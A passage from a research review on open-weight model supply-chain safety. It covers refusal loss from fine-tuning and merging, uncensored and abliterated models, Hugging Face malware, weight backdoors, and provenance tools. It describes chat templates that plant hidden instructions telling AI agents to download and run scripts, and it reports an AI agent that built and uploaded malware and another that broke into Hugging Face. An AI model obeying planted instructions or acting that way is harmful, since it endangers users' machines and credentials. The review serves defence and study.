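In the same work, ordinary harmless data from a cleaned version of Alpaca did comparatively modest damage. The 75.4% in Guo and colleagues' experiment therefore doesn't hold for Alpaca under all training settings.

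### What public derivatives have lost

*Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026) examined fine-tuned models published by other people, starting with 2,688 derivatives of four popular base models with 1 to 2 billion parameters, collected from Hugging Face in January 2026. Keyword searches narrowed these to 1,298 whose model cards mentioned fine-tuning or safety. Han and Takahashi then used a language model to check what the cards covered: 1,067 described the task, 362 described the training data and 147 mentioned safety. Those 147 are 5.5% of all the derivatives collected, and they can include cards announcing that the publisher had deliberately removed the model's refusals.

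Han and Takahashi hand-picked derivatives of Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen3 1.7B to test, mostly from the better-documented models. They chose them to cover a variety of tasks and training methods, and included some deliberately unsafe models. Because the sample wasn't random, its averages don't estimate the loss across Hugging Face. Han and Takahashi later tested a few larger models.

The table gives average scores out of 100. The safety score is the share of harmful prompts that a model handled safely, averaged over five benchmarks. The other score is the share of harmless requests that the model accepted. "Patched" models are those that Han and Takahashi repaired without further training.

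| Family (derivatives) | Safety: original | Derivatives | Patched | Harmless accepted: original | Derivatives | Patched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B (8) | 55.8 | 50.9 | 59.3 | 27.4 | 30.0 | 27.9 |
| Qwen3 1.7B (4) | 64.0 | 64.7 | 68.2 | 46.4 | 26.3 | 24.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (4) | 64.6 | 66.0 | 67.2 | 35.1 | 31.3 | 26.9 |
| Qwen3.5 27B (4) | 55.0 | 52.7 | 58.3 | 44.6 | 41.1 | 33.5 |

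The small Llama derivatives scored 4.9 points lower on safety than the original instruct model, but much of that gap may not be safety lost from the instruct model. One of the eight "derivatives" is Meta's pretrained Llama 3.2 1B, which came before the instruct model and scored 17.5 points lower. Two others probably descend from the pretrained model, in which case they never had the instruct model's refusals to lose. In the one weight matrix that Han and Takahashi compared, all three differ from the instruct model by 18.3%, while the other five differ by 0.9% to 3.8%. One of the two probable descendants scored 14.2 points lower than the instruct model even though its publisher had trained it on a content-safety dataset. The remaining five scored only 0.9 points lower on average.

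Individual models also differ widely from the average. Among the small Qwen derivatives, a programming model's safety score fell by 13.5 points, while a tool-using model's rose by 18.5. But the tool-using model also accepted far fewer harmless requests, scoring almost 30 points below the original model, so much of its safety gain could come from refusing too often.

Differences of a few points mean little here. Three language models judged each answer, and the majority decided. All three agreed on only 22.4% of answers, less than the 25% expected from three coin tosses. The majority verdicts agreed well with a separate AI judge on HarmBench, one of the main safety benchmarks. Still, using a single judge instead of the majority could turn the patch's apparent safety gain in the small models into a loss.

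To make the patch, Han and Takahashi compared the original instruct model's average internal activity on harmful and harmless prompts. The difference gives a direction v in each layer. They then changed certain weight matrices W in the derivatives by

ΔW = λ · v(vᵀW)

With λ = 0.2, this strengthens the part of each matrix's output along v by 20%, so the model reacts more strongly to signs of harm. One small adapter file works for every model derived from the same original.

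The patch raised the average safety score above the original's in all four families. But it also raised the scores of the small instruct models, so it seems to make models more cautious in general rather than restore exactly what fine-tuning removed. Patched models also accepted fewer harmless requests, with a small drop in the 1B Llama models and a drop of 7.6 points in the 27B Qwen models. Han and Takahashi computed v from other prompts in the same benchmarks they used for testing, so the gains could be smaller on different kinds of requests.

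### When merging preserves refusals

*One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch* (Hammoud and colleagues, 2024) found that adding one misaligned model to a merge can make the merged model unsafe, as summarised in *A Single Suffix to Break Them All* (Zhe, Tan and colleagues, 2026). Later results suggest that a model can have this effect simply because it hasn't been trained to refuse, and that adding models with intact safety training does little harm.

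In *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025) merged instruction-tuned models with their pretrained base versions. Developers have a good reason to do this, since a half-and-half blend raised the accuracy of Gemma 3 12B on a hard knowledge test from 39.8% to 44.1% and made its confidence a better guide to whether it was right. But scores fell sharply on ToxiGen, a test about toxic statements in which higher scores are safer.

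| Share of base weights | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 86.4 | 58.2 | 58.1 | 54.6 | 43.3 | 43.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 82.8 | 58.1 | 58.0 | 58.3 | 58.5 | 60.3 |

With 10% base weights, Gemma scored 76.2% on instruction following, down from 77.1%, so an ordinary test of usefulness would not have revealed the change. Qwen's blends scored up to 2.5 points below its public base model on safety, although a gap that small may be noise. Hu and colleagues say that no blend was less safe than the base.

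Zhe and colleagues got a very different result. They fine-tuned chat models separately on five harmless datasets covering general instructions, programming and mathematics, merged the resulting models in pairs, and tested the merged models on plainly harmful requests from the AdvBench benchmark. Average harmful compliance was 0% for Llama 2 7B and 13B, 1% for Llama 3 8B, and 3% to 4% for models from DeepSeek, Qwen and Gemma. Li, Zhang and colleagues likewise found that merges of unaltered models were about as safe as the models that went into them.

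The arithmetic of merging explains most of the difference. Let P be the pretrained weights and a the change made by instruction and safety training, so that the chat model is P + a. Let t₁ and t₂ be the changes from fine-tuning the chat model on two tasks. Then

chat model blended with a share s of its base = P + (1 − s)a

average of the two task models = P + a + (t₁ + t₂)/2

Blending with the base model shrinks the safety training along with everything else in a. Averaging two task models keeps a at full strength, because both contain it, and halves any damage each task did to refusals.

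This doesn't explain why Gemma's score fell 28 points with the first 10% of base weights but hardly at all with the next 10%. Hu and colleagues don't explain the sudden drop either, and it may partly come from how they ran the test. ToxiGen also doesn't measure refusals, so these scores are not rates of harmful compliance.

Zhe and colleagues' models had also kept their refusals before merging, unlike those of Guo and colleagues, even though both groups used Alpaca. The amount of training can't explain the difference, since one pass over Zhe and colleagues' 20,000 Alpaca examples takes about 1,250 weight updates, while Guo and colleagues' run on 100 examples took 25. Guo and colleagues used a learning rate five times as high, repeated the same examples five times and tested on a different benchmark. Any of these could matter, and Guo and colleagues mention earlier work that attributes such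 damage to aggressive training settings. The near-zero rates therefore apply to merges of gently fine-tuned models and are weak evidence about merging models whose refusals are already damaged.

The pharmacy team should find out whether its Spanish fine-tune started from the instruct model or the pretrained one. A model card that lists only "Llama 3.1 8B" could mean either. If the fine-tune started from the pretrained model, the half-and-half merge may have halved many of the weight changes made by the assistant's safety training, even if the Spanish model contains nothing bad.

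### When a harmful answer is useless

Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, found that fine-tuning can produce answers that neither refuse a harmful request nor help with it, such as "C" in reply to a request for bomb-making instructions. They also found that automated judges often label such answers unsafe. They trained adapters on four tasks with checkable answers, chose the most accurate version of each model, and had Meta's safety classifier Llama Guard 3 judge these models' answers to 1,840 harmful questions. The table gives the share of answers it labelled harmful.

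| Fine-tuning task | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.1% | 27.0% | 6.8% |
| School mathematics | 6.9% | 8.5% | 7.0% |
| Science with reasoning | 3.6% | 14.2% | 5.7% |
| Multiple-choice science | 6.5% | 48.7% | 35.8% |
| True-or-false questions | 7.8% | 5.2% | 7.1% |

Both Qwen models appeared far more dangerous after multiple-choice training, but when the researchers read the models' replies to harmful questions, many were single letters, like the correct answers in the training data. Excluding those two results, harmless fine-tuning changed the 8B models' scores by less than 3 points and made the 4B model considerably safer. All of this fine-tuning used adapters, so the results fit the small effect that adapters had in most of Guo and colleagues' tests.

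The choice of benchmark can also change the conclusion. After mathematics training, Llama 3.1 8B looked safer than the original on one benchmark and less safe on another. In Guo and colleagues' results, the unmodified Llama 3.1 8B Instruct complied with 6.2% of requests on HEx-PHI but about 55% on the StrongREJECT benchmark. On StrongREJECT, fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples removed most of the benefit of the extra safety training and left the model about as safe as the original.

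This objection weakens some of the results above more than others. After fine-tuning on 5,000 examples, Guo and colleagues' Llama model scored 28.0% on MMLU, barely better than guessing, so many of its "harmful" answers may have been worthless. Wang and colleagues counted any answer without a refusal phrase as compliance, so nonsense would have counted too. But Qwen 2.5 7B still scored 69.7% on MMLU after fine-tuning on 100 examples, and it complied with 63.6% of harmful requests. A general loss of ability can't easily explain that result, so ordinary fine-tuning can probably remove refusals from a model that remains capable of doing harm.

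Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend reporting perplexity next to every safety score. Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to another language model, and high values often indicate incoherent answers. The pharmacy team should also track how many harmless questions its assistant refuses, since a model can get an excellent safety score by refusing nearly everything. Reading 50 of the answers the judge labelled harmful would show whether the assistant had started giving dangerous advice or had just stopped making sense.

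## What has been found in public model repositories?

Publishers have deliberately removed refusals from thousands of models on Hugging Face, and many advertise it. Criminals have also uploaded malware there, hidden in scripts, templates and other files that accompany the weights. Researchers have learned about triggered backdoors in the weights themselves mainly from models they built to study them. An ordinary file scan can't detect these backdoors, so a clean result isn't evidence that a model has none.

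### Long chains and thin documentation

Some models on Hugging Face are nearly 40 generations of changes removed from their original base. Laufer and colleagues found that many family trees are shallow, with one popular model and a large number of direct children, but others keep branching.

Each generation can introduce a new defect. If, for illustration, every step had an independent 1% chance of adding one, a model 40 steps from its base would have a 33% chance of a defect somewhere in its ancestry, compared with 3% for a model three steps away. Later training would remove some of these defects.

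On average, a parent model's card is about twice as long as the card of a model derived from it, a difference of about 5,000 characters. About 30% of derivatives have cards with a phrase such as "automatically generated", which suggests that fine-tuning software produced at least part of the text. Models with declared relatives almost always have a card, but it may be only a few characters long. A team that downloads a model several generations down may therefore have to read its ancestors' cards to find out how it was trained.

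The licence on a model card is also a poor guide to the model's origins. In about 15% of 320,065 parent-child pairs, the two models' cards list different licences. Google's Gemma licence requires anyone who shares a derivative to include the agreement. But when the card for a child of a Gemma-licensed model lists a different licence, that licence is most often Apache 2.0 or MIT, which have no such requirement.

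Laufer and colleagues could count only the family links that uploaders declared. Most uploaders declare none, so the real family trees are probably larger. The most downloaded model in the data was a filter for sexually explicit images, so at least one public safety component is very widely used.

### Models without refusals

Some publishers remove refusals by fine-tuning a model on examples that contain no refusals. Others use abliteration, which needs no further training. They find the direction in the model's internal activity associated with refusing and edit the weights to suppress it. This is roughly the reverse of Han and Takahashi's patch, which strengthens a model's reaction to signs of harm.

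In *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), the security firm 10a Labs searched Hugging Face for models published between January 2024 and early March 2026, using keywords such as "uncensored" and the accounts of known publishers. The firm then used GPT-5 to sort the 17,727 candidates, which left 12,360 repositories: 3,471 original uncensored models, 8,164 compressed copies, 547 merges and 178 datasets. These are counts of repositories, so the number of distinct models is much smaller.

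Publishers released about 89 original uncensored models a month until November 2025, when a free tool let people uncensor a model with a single command. Over the next four and a half months, they averaged about 338 a month.

The copies make these models hard to withdraw. Three accounts made 52% of them, and one publisher's 192 originals had about 1,800 copies on other accounts. One of the three accounts has since disappeared from Hugging Face along with its models, but removing one account doesn't affect copies elsewhere.

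The 547 merges matter most to a team like the pharmacy's, but that count may be too low because a keyword search could easily miss a merge with an uncensored ancestor and an ordinary name.

In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) looked for language models that lack safeguards but aren't advertised as such. They linked 17,104 models to their parent models and training datasets, labelled a small number by hand, and used a program to infer the remaining labels from these links. One example is Nous-Capybara-7B-V1.9, whose name doesn't indicate whether it has safeguards. Its parent model had none, and the creators of its three training datasets had deliberately removed refusals and similar content.

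The program labelled 11,598 models as uncensored. Lin and colleagues tested a random sample of 84 of these and found that all 84 were uncensored. The program therefore probably mislabelled fewer than about 3.5% of the 11,598, though the sample doesn't measure how many uncensored models it missed.

This total isn't comparable with the one from 10a Labs, because Lin and colleagues also counted models that never had safeguards, such as Mistral's original 7B base model, which has over 19 million downloads. The broader definition is more useful for choosing a merge partner, because Hu and colleagues' merged models became less safe when the partner had never had safety training.

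In an earlier survey, *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, Sokhansanj (2025) collected 8,608 repositories by keyword and gave 50 unsafe requests to 20 of the modified models and five unmodified ones. The modified models complied with 80.0% of the requests on average and the unmodified ones with 19.2%. Partial compliance counted as compliance but nonsense did not, so useless answers shouldn't inflate these rates as they do some other harmful compliance rates. Sokhansanj chose large, recent models from different families rather than a random sample, so 80.0% is not an estimate for all 8,608 repositories.

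A different judge could have changed these figures a lot. Sokhansanj labelled 300 answers by hand and compared five candidate judges against those labels. GPT-5's judgement of whether the model had complied matched the hand label 99.7% of the time. The rate was 94.3% for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and 68.3% for Llama 3.3 70B, both open-weight models.

A model can also have weak refusals even if nobody has modified it. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (2026) reports that five public models with altered or omitted safety training complied with 82% to 100% of harmful requests. Mistral 7B Instruct v0.3, an unmodified official release, complied with 95%. A team could therefore avoid every model labelled "uncensored" and still build on one that rarely refuses harmful requests.

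Uncensored models are a small part of what people download. Sokhansanj counted 43.1 million downloads for the whole collection of these models, though download figures were missing for about a tenth of the repositories. A single ordinary model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had 38.4 million.

### What a security flag means

Security companies also scan public models and publish warnings about them. In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) studied 16,977 Hugging Face models that the company Protect AI had flagged by January 2026. They call these models vulnerable because they were flagged, not because of their refusals or values. The flags cover code that can run when a program loads the file, unsafe operations that run when the model is in use, and backdoors built into the model's architecture (the fixed procedure that uses the weights). An architectural backdoor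 can have a trigger, but it is an extra step in the procedure rather than something the model learned in training.

A flag doesn't show that anyone attacked the model, either. The flagged model that appears most often in other people's code is a tiny one Hugging Face made to test its own software. YOLO11, a mainstream image-recognition model, has 100 fine-tuned children, the most of any flagged model.

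Of the flagged models, 3,765 declare a parent, and 57 of those (about 1.5%) have a parent that is also flagged. Nguyen and colleagues also found 419 declared children of flagged models, 43 of which were flagged. The 57 and the 43 should match, because both count flagged models with a flagged parent, so at least one is wrong. By either count, most flagged models with a declared parent have an unflagged parent, so they probably acquired the problem when their own publishers saved or altered the files.

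These figures could miss many cases of inheritance, because scanners don't check every model. Nguyen and colleagues traced 24 models fine-tuned from a popular flagged classifier that labels text as positive or negative, and most had no scan results. Only four had switched to a weights-only format. The other 20 kept a format that can hold code, but they don't necessarily contain the parent's code, because saving a fine-tuned model normally writes a new file.

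The warnings seem to have little effect on developers. Nguyen and colleagues found 3,757 of the flagged models in the code of 5,040 public projects on GitHub. They looked for recurring patterns in 1,156 of the Python files and found none that included a check on where the model came from. Some developers had explicitly allowed a flagged model to run its own code.

### Malware cases in 2026

Three security companies or researchers reported malicious uploads to Hugging Face between May and November 2026. The table gives the main facts of each case.

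| Date found | Finder | Repositories | Location of the harmful part | Known reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 May | HiddenLayer | 7 | A script that users ran themselves | About 244,000 downloads of one repository, probably mostly fake |
| 24 November | JFrog | 13 | Code that ran while the model loaded | No known victims |
| 26 November | Düzgün | 5 | Chat templates, plus a program attached to two models | 2,428 downloads |

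The May case was a counterfeit safety component. According to The Hacker News (2026), OpenAI had released Privacy Filter in April. The model finds and removes personal information in text, and the pharmacy team might well want one like it for its customers' messages. In *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), HiddenLayer describes a fake version with an almost identical model card. The card included instructions to run a script, which installed password-stealing software on Windows computers.

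The fake became the top trending repository on Hugging Face, with 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer thinks the numbers were almost certainly inflated, because 657 of the accounts that liked it had names that fit one of two patterns and looked automatically generated. Popularity is therefore a poor reason to trust an upload. HiddenLayer also found six repositories on another account that contained a nearly identical script. One was labeled in its name as a merge, another as a distilled model and a third as an uncensored model.

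ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) recounts JFrog's report of an AI agent that built malware and uploaded it as a fake Llama model. The model stole passwords and access keys from any machine that loaded it and allowed its code to run. Fourteen seconds after the upload, the agent tested the malware on its own machine and published its own keys.

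Five hours later, the same account uploaded a "model" that contained no weights, and Hugging Face showed no warning about it. The total of 13 repositories overstates the threat, since nine were tests of how files load and two were for storing stolen data. Hugging Face disabled all 13 the same day.

Two days later, Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on the site and found five malicious models. All five were in GGUF, a file format popular for running models on personal computers. (The "victims" in the title are downloads, and one person can download a model more than once.)

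The attackers had altered the models' chat templates. A chat template is a small program that turns a conversation into the exact text the model reads, and it can add instructions that the user never sees. In two models, the altered template added an instruction to start every answer with a command. A user who ran the command would start spyware that the attacker had attached to the end of the model file.

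The other three models behaved much like the triggered backdoors in earlier sections. If a user's message contained the words "What is", the template added a false instruction telling any AI agent with access to the computer to download and run a script. But the trigger was in the template, so a team that tested the weights with its own clean template would have found nothing wrong.

ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) reports that one attacker uploaded two models with clean templates, then replaced the templates on 26 November. Antivirus programs and Pickle file scanners did not flag the live models.

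Düzgün's search focused on altered templates and on data hidden in GGUF files. It could find only models that were still online, so it could not find JFrog's 13 repositories, which were already gone. For these reasons, five in 3.27 million is not the rate of malicious models on Hugging Face.

An attacker who broke into Hugging Face might be able to change models under their publishers' real names. In 2026, an intruder used an autonomous AI agent to break in and steal internal credentials. The company said in July that it had seen no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets, as Axios reported in *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026).

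### Why file scans can't rule out a backdoor in the weights

None of these malware cases involved hidden behaviour learned in training. Tests of public models have found other defects, such as skewed values in reward models and a judge that accepted empty answers. By contrast, researchers created nearly all the triggered backdoors described in earlier sections.

Attackers may have little reason to plant backdoors in weights now. The criminals behind the 2026 cases wanted passwords, access keys and cryptocurrency, which ordinary malware can steal as soon as someone runs it. A backdoor in a reward model or merge partner helps an attacker only if somebody builds the right product from it and the backdoor still works in that product.

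But a backdoor of this kind would be much harder to discover. Malware has to contact a server, copy files or start programs, and each of these leaves evidence. A backdoored reward model just gives some answers higher scores than they deserve. If the pharmacy assistant recommended one maker's tablets too often, the team might blame its own training data.

A file scanner looks for code, known malware and violations of the file format, so it would miss a backdoor in the weights. Lelle's poisoned safety filters had the same kinds of numbers in the same arrangement as the clean ones, and any of those numbers would be valid in a harmless model. Düzgün's repair tool doesn't change the weights, so it would clean a poisoned template but leave a trained-in backdoor in place.

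Suppose that one public model in 1,000 had a backdoor in its weights. Hugging Face would then have more than 3,000 backdoored models, but Düzgün's scan would still have found only five malicious ones, because a file scanner would pass models with backdoored weights as often as clean ones. One in 1,000 of the models that passed the scanner would therefore still have a backdoor. Also testing the weights or behaviour, with a test that caught 90% of backdoored models and wrongly flagged 5% of clean ones, would lower that to about one in 9,500 of the models that passed.

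## What can provenance checks establish?

Provenance checks can show whether a file is the one its publisher released and, less reliably, which models it descends from, but not whether the model is sound. A publisher can sign a backdoored model as easily as a clean one, and tests that trace ancestry through the weights find no link between a defective teacher and a student distilled from it. Ancestry is most useful after somebody has found a defect, because it identifies other models that may share the defect.

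### Hashes, pinned versions and signatures

The simplest check compares hashes. The publisher lists the hash of each file, the pharmacy team computes the hash of its own copy, and a match means the two files are identical. Hugging Face also gives every saved state of a repository an identifier called a commit hash. A team can pin its download to one commit, so that its software keeps fetching that version even if the publisher uploads a new one. Pinning the first version would have protected users of the two models whose chat templates an attacker replaced in November 2026. But pinning also blocks fixes, so the team has to watch for those itself.

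An attacker who controls the page that lists the hashes can replace a file and its hash together. Digital signatures address this problem because anyone can check the publisher's signature on the hashes, and only someone with the publisher's private key can produce it.

*Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced a free tool that signs models of any format and size. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, has since made the tool's signature format a standard, OpenSSF Model Signing. To verify a model, the tool first checks that the signature is valid, then recomputes the files' hashes and compares them with the signed ones, according to the documentation of *model-signing 1.1.1*. If the publisher signs through the Sigstore service, the signature is also recorded in a public log that accepts new entries but no changes. The publisher can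 search this log for signatures someone else made in its name.

The person checking a signature has to know whose it should be. The example command in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* includes the identity that the user expects. The counterfeit Privacy Filter from the previous section came from an account called Open-OSS. If that account had signed its files, the signature would have been valid, and the check would have failed only for a team that specified OpenAI as the expected signer.

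There doesn't seem to be a published count of signed models. HiddenLayer, which helped develop the tool, says NVIDIA's model catalogue and Google's Kaggle are adopting the standard. Signatures offer no protection unless someone checks them.

### The file people run may not be the file the developer signed

Many people run a quantized copy of a model, often made by someone other than the original developer. The developer's signature covers the full-precision weights, and quantization changes every weight file, so that signature can't verify the copy. Whoever made the copy can sign it, but their signature doesn't show that the copy came from the developer's weights.

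One solution is to repeat the quantization and see whether the result is identical. Programmers already run this kind of test on ordinary software, and over 96% of packages in Debian, a version of Linux, pass. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) found that none of the 198 most popular usable GGUF repositories on Hugging Face gave enough information to repeat the quantization. The original weights and any calibration data were available for 148 of them, but no repository recorded the build environment, meaning the compiler, processor type and arithmetic settings used for the quantization software.

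Quantization searches for the scale that best fits each small group of weights. Some processors multiply and add in one step, rounding once instead of twice. This tiny difference can change which scale the search selects, and therefore the bytes in the file.

The score is zero partly because the GGUF format has no field for the build environment, so the files may still be reproducible. Liu and Tsai tried to reproduce files from four of the repositories. They couldn't reproduce any files of the most popular type from the model cards alone. After they worked out the missing arithmetic setting and, for some models, the precision of each matrix, they reproduced seven of eight files exactly. They also found a compiler setting that gave identical files on every platform they tested and worsened perplexity by only 0.06%, so publishers could fix much of this problem with little loss of quality.

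If repeating the quantization produced an exact match, that would show that nobody had tampered with the model during quantization, but not that the original weights were safe. An attacker can prepare full-precision weights so that an honest quantization brings out a defect, much like the models that become dangerous only after merging or fine-tuning. Anyone who repeated the quantization would then get the same defective file.

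### Bills of materials

A bill of materials is a machine-readable list of a system's components. In May, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published minimum elements for an AI system's bill of materials, backed by the cybersecurity agencies of all seven countries. For each model, these include the producer, version, hash and training methods. They also cover lineage, including any model the developer fine-tuned or distilled from and any known derivatives.

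The elements are voluntary and add to those for ordinary software, which CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, updated in July in *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026). The joint guidance from NCSC New Zealand goes a little further and tells organisations to require an AI bill of materials or equivalent documentation. The G7 group says a bill of materials is not enough by itself and recommends connecting it to tools such as vulnerability scanners and security advisories.

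A bill of materials is also only as accurate as its author. In a draft proposal for an internet standard, Sharif points out that two common formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, record lineage but provide no cryptographic way to verify it. The G7 list includes a signature, but this only identifies who wrote the document and shows that nobody has changed it since. If the publisher of the pharmacy team's Spanish model didn't know that one of the models merged into it was uncensored, the list would omit that fact even if it was signed and looked complete.

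### Tracing ancestry through the weights

Most models on Hugging Face don't list a parent. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) cites a measurement that puts the share at over 60%, and the figure in the first section would put it above 70%. Some of these models were trained from scratch and have no parent, but for the rest, the weights may be the only evidence of which model they came from.

Bin Adil and Aamir's tool, modelDNA, reads small samples from fixed positions in a model's weights and compares them with the same positions in 37 well-known base models. Fine-tuning changes most weights very little, so a fine-tuned model still closely resembles its base. Even a heavily quantized copy of Mistral 7B had a cosine similarity of 0.998 with the original, compared with 0.003 for an unrelated model of the same shape. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the check takes about two minutes and a download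 of 100 to 300 megabytes, instead of 15 gigabytes.

In a test on 13 models with well-documented parents, modelDNA picked the right parent every time and reported no false matches among 107 unrelated pairs. That is too few pairs to rule out a false-match rate of almost 3%. The tool failed to match one model to its parent because the developer had added layers, and it can compare only models with the same number of layers.

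Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, developed a test that still works when somebody has rearranged the weights to hide their origin. A language model consists of blocks, each of which adds a correction to the numbers passing through it. In the simplest design, a block computes its correction with two matrices, and the test multiplies them together to get a square matrix M. Independently trained models all tend to develop large values on M's diagonal, so the test removes the part they have in common:

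E = M − (tr(M) / d) · I

Here tr(M) is the sum of M's diagonal entries, d is its number of rows, and I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. If M has rows (3, 1) and (2, 1), the diagonal sums to 4, so the test subtracts 4/2 = 2 from each diagonal entry and leaves (1, 1) and (2, −1). The lineage score is the average cosine similarity between the two models' E matrices. Shuffling a block's internal units changes both of its matrices, but the changes cancel when the two are multiplied, so the score stays the same.

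The table gives average scores for small language models with 30 million parameters.

| Model compared with its source | Lineage score |
|---|---|
| Quantized copy | 0.999 |
| Fine-tuned with a folded-in adapter | 0.998 |
| Fine-tuned, all weights | 0.980 |
| 30% to 70% of weights removed | 0.937 |
| Student distilled from the source | 0.002 |
| Independently trained model | 0.003 |

These averages come from only three source models, but a check on public models gave similar results. Llama 2 7B scored 0.995 with its chat version and below 0.001 with seven independently trained models of the same shape. Code Llama, which Meta had trained much further on code, scored 0.336, so long training weakens the signal but doesn't necessarily erase it.

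A high score shows only that two models have a common ancestor. The score is the same in both directions, so it can't show which model came first. Two unrelated fine-tunes of Llama 3.1 8B would presumably also score close to 1 with each other, although neither contains anything from the other. If someone found a backdoor in the pharmacy team's Spanish fine-tune and used only this test to trace it, they would have to suspect every model in the Llama 3.1 8B family.

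Some similarities don't indicate common ancestry. In *Who Built This Model?*, Chen, Shang and Liu (2026) measure the size of each layer's weight matrices as the square root of the sum of the squared weights, then compare how this size rises and falls through the network. Across more than 110 pairs of models, similarity was highest for models from the same base, lower for models of different sizes from the same series, and lowest for independently developed models.

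The middle group makes defects harder to trace. Qwen 2.5 3B and 7B have similar profiles because Alibaba trained them in similar ways, but a backdoor in one wouldn't be in the other unless both were trained on the same bad data. Chen and colleagues also measure the directions in which the matrices stretch their inputs, to separate models built on the same base.

In a public dispute in 2025, an anonymous group used a related measure to compare Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE with Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. The group reported a correlation of 0.927 between the two models' layer-by-layer profiles, while unrelated models typically scored 0.3 to 0.7. Huawei denied that its model derived from Alibaba's. Bin Adil and Aamir conclude from this case that a similarity score means little without scores for unrelated models to compare it with, and their tool reports both.

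### Recovering the recipe of a merge

Because most merges are weighted sums, a merged model's weights usually lie between those of its parents. Suppose the pharmacy team suspects that model M is an undeclared merge of X and Y, and samples the same three weights from all three models.

| | Parent X | Parent Y | Suspect M |
|---|---|---|---|
| First weight | 10 | 14 | 11 |
| Second weight | 20 | 18 | 19.5 |
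| Third weight | 30 | 34 | 31 |

Comparing the models directly isn't much help, because X and Y already have a cosine similarity of 0.99. Most of that comes from their common base. The test therefore looks at differences. If the two shares add up to one, then

M − X ≈ β · (Y − X)

where β is Y's share. From X to Y, the weights change by (4, −2, 4), and from X to M by (1, −0.5, 1). The best-fitting share is

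β = (1×4 + 0.5×2 + 1×4) / (4² + 2² + 4²) = 9/36 = 0.25

So M is 75% X and 25% Y. The evidence for a merge is that the same proportions fit all three weights exactly.

Now suppose the suspect's weights are (11, 21, 30). This model differs from X by (1, 1, 0), and the best-fitting share of Y is only 0.06. Adding Y reduces the unexplained distance by only about 3%, from 1.41 to 1.37, so the model is probably another fine-tune of X or of the base.

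With real models, modelDNA fits about 500,000 sampled weights. Adding an irrelevant parent can remove about 25% of the leftover difference by chance, so the tool reports a merge only when the reduction is at least 30%. For the public merge NeuralPipe-7B, it estimated parent shares of 64.4% and 35.6%, with a 78% reduction in the leftover difference. The published recipe uses different proportions in different layers, and modelDNA's layer-by-layer estimates closely matched it.

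Monarch-7B's creator had published shares of 36%, 34% and 30%, and the tool estimated them at 37.1%, 34.7% and 29.1%. Even so, it did not classify the model as a merge. The merging method had randomly discarded part of each task vector, which left so much noise that the reduction was only 22%.

The method needs the right list of candidates. When Bin Adil and Aamir gave it some of a model's more distant ancestors but not its actual parent, it assigned 44% to one of them, a figure that reflected distant ancestry rather than the model's recipe. When they gave it the true parent and two decoys, it assigned the parent 100%. The method is therefore well suited to checking whether a particular model contains a fine-tune already known to be bad. Estimating that fine-tune's share of the model is also useful, because the share affects whether an ordinary backdoor still works.

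### Tracing ancestry through answers

If the suspect model is available only through a company's website or API, outsiders cannot examine its weights. *Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) infers ancestry from the model's answers to multiple-choice questions. Correct answers are poor evidence because unrelated models often give them too. Stemma therefore picks 40 questions on which the source model clearly and consistently chooses the same wrong option, even when the options are reordered, and unrelated models rarely choose that option.

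With Qwen 2.5 7B as the source, its instruct version gave the same answer as the source to 39 of 40 such questions. Qwen3 1.7B, which Zhang and colleagues count as unrelated, matched on 10. The gap was smaller on 40 randomly chosen questions, where the instruct version matched on 32 and Qwen3 1.7B on 21.

Stemma's evaluation covered 770 pairs of public models, 98 of them related. The method had an AUROC of 0.967, and with the threshold set to allow 1% false matches, it detected 87.8% of the related pairs. Four earlier methods detected between 7% and 19%, mainly because many of the suspected derivatives used a chat format that the source models didn't. When every model received plain prompts, the best earlier method detected 81.6% and Stemma detected 89.8%.

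A false-match rate of 1% is low for checking one suspect but high for searching a repository. Suppose a defective model has 1,000 descendants among the 3.27 million public models on Hugging Face. At the rates in the test, Stemma would find 878 of them and wrongly match about 32,700 other models, so fewer than 3% of its matches would be correct. Anyone searching a repository would first need to narrow the candidates, for instance to models of the right size and date, and then confirm matches by checking the weights. Zhang and colleagues also assume that the suspect's provider hasn't altered the model to defeat the check.

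Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models*, offer a mathematical guarantee. Their method measures how far each candidate's answers are from the suspect's, then tests whether any candidate is closer than chance would explain. If so, it moves the closest one to a list of likely ancestors and tests the rest again. It stops when no remaining candidate stands out. The guarantee is

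P(the list contains every true ancestor among the candidates) ≥ 1 − α

where the user chooses α, such as 5%. In a test with two true ancestors among 50 candidates, the list contained both 96% of the time and had 2.1 models on average. The models had at most 3 billion parameters.

The guarantee holds only in the limit of a very large number of prompts, and it covers only ancestors the user included as candidates. It also requires the ancestors' answers to be measurably closer to the suspect model's than other candidates' answers are. If long training has erased that resemblance, the test can't reliably identify the ancestor. Even when all these conditions hold, the guarantee covers only where a model came from, not whether it has defects.

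### Defects that bypass the family tree

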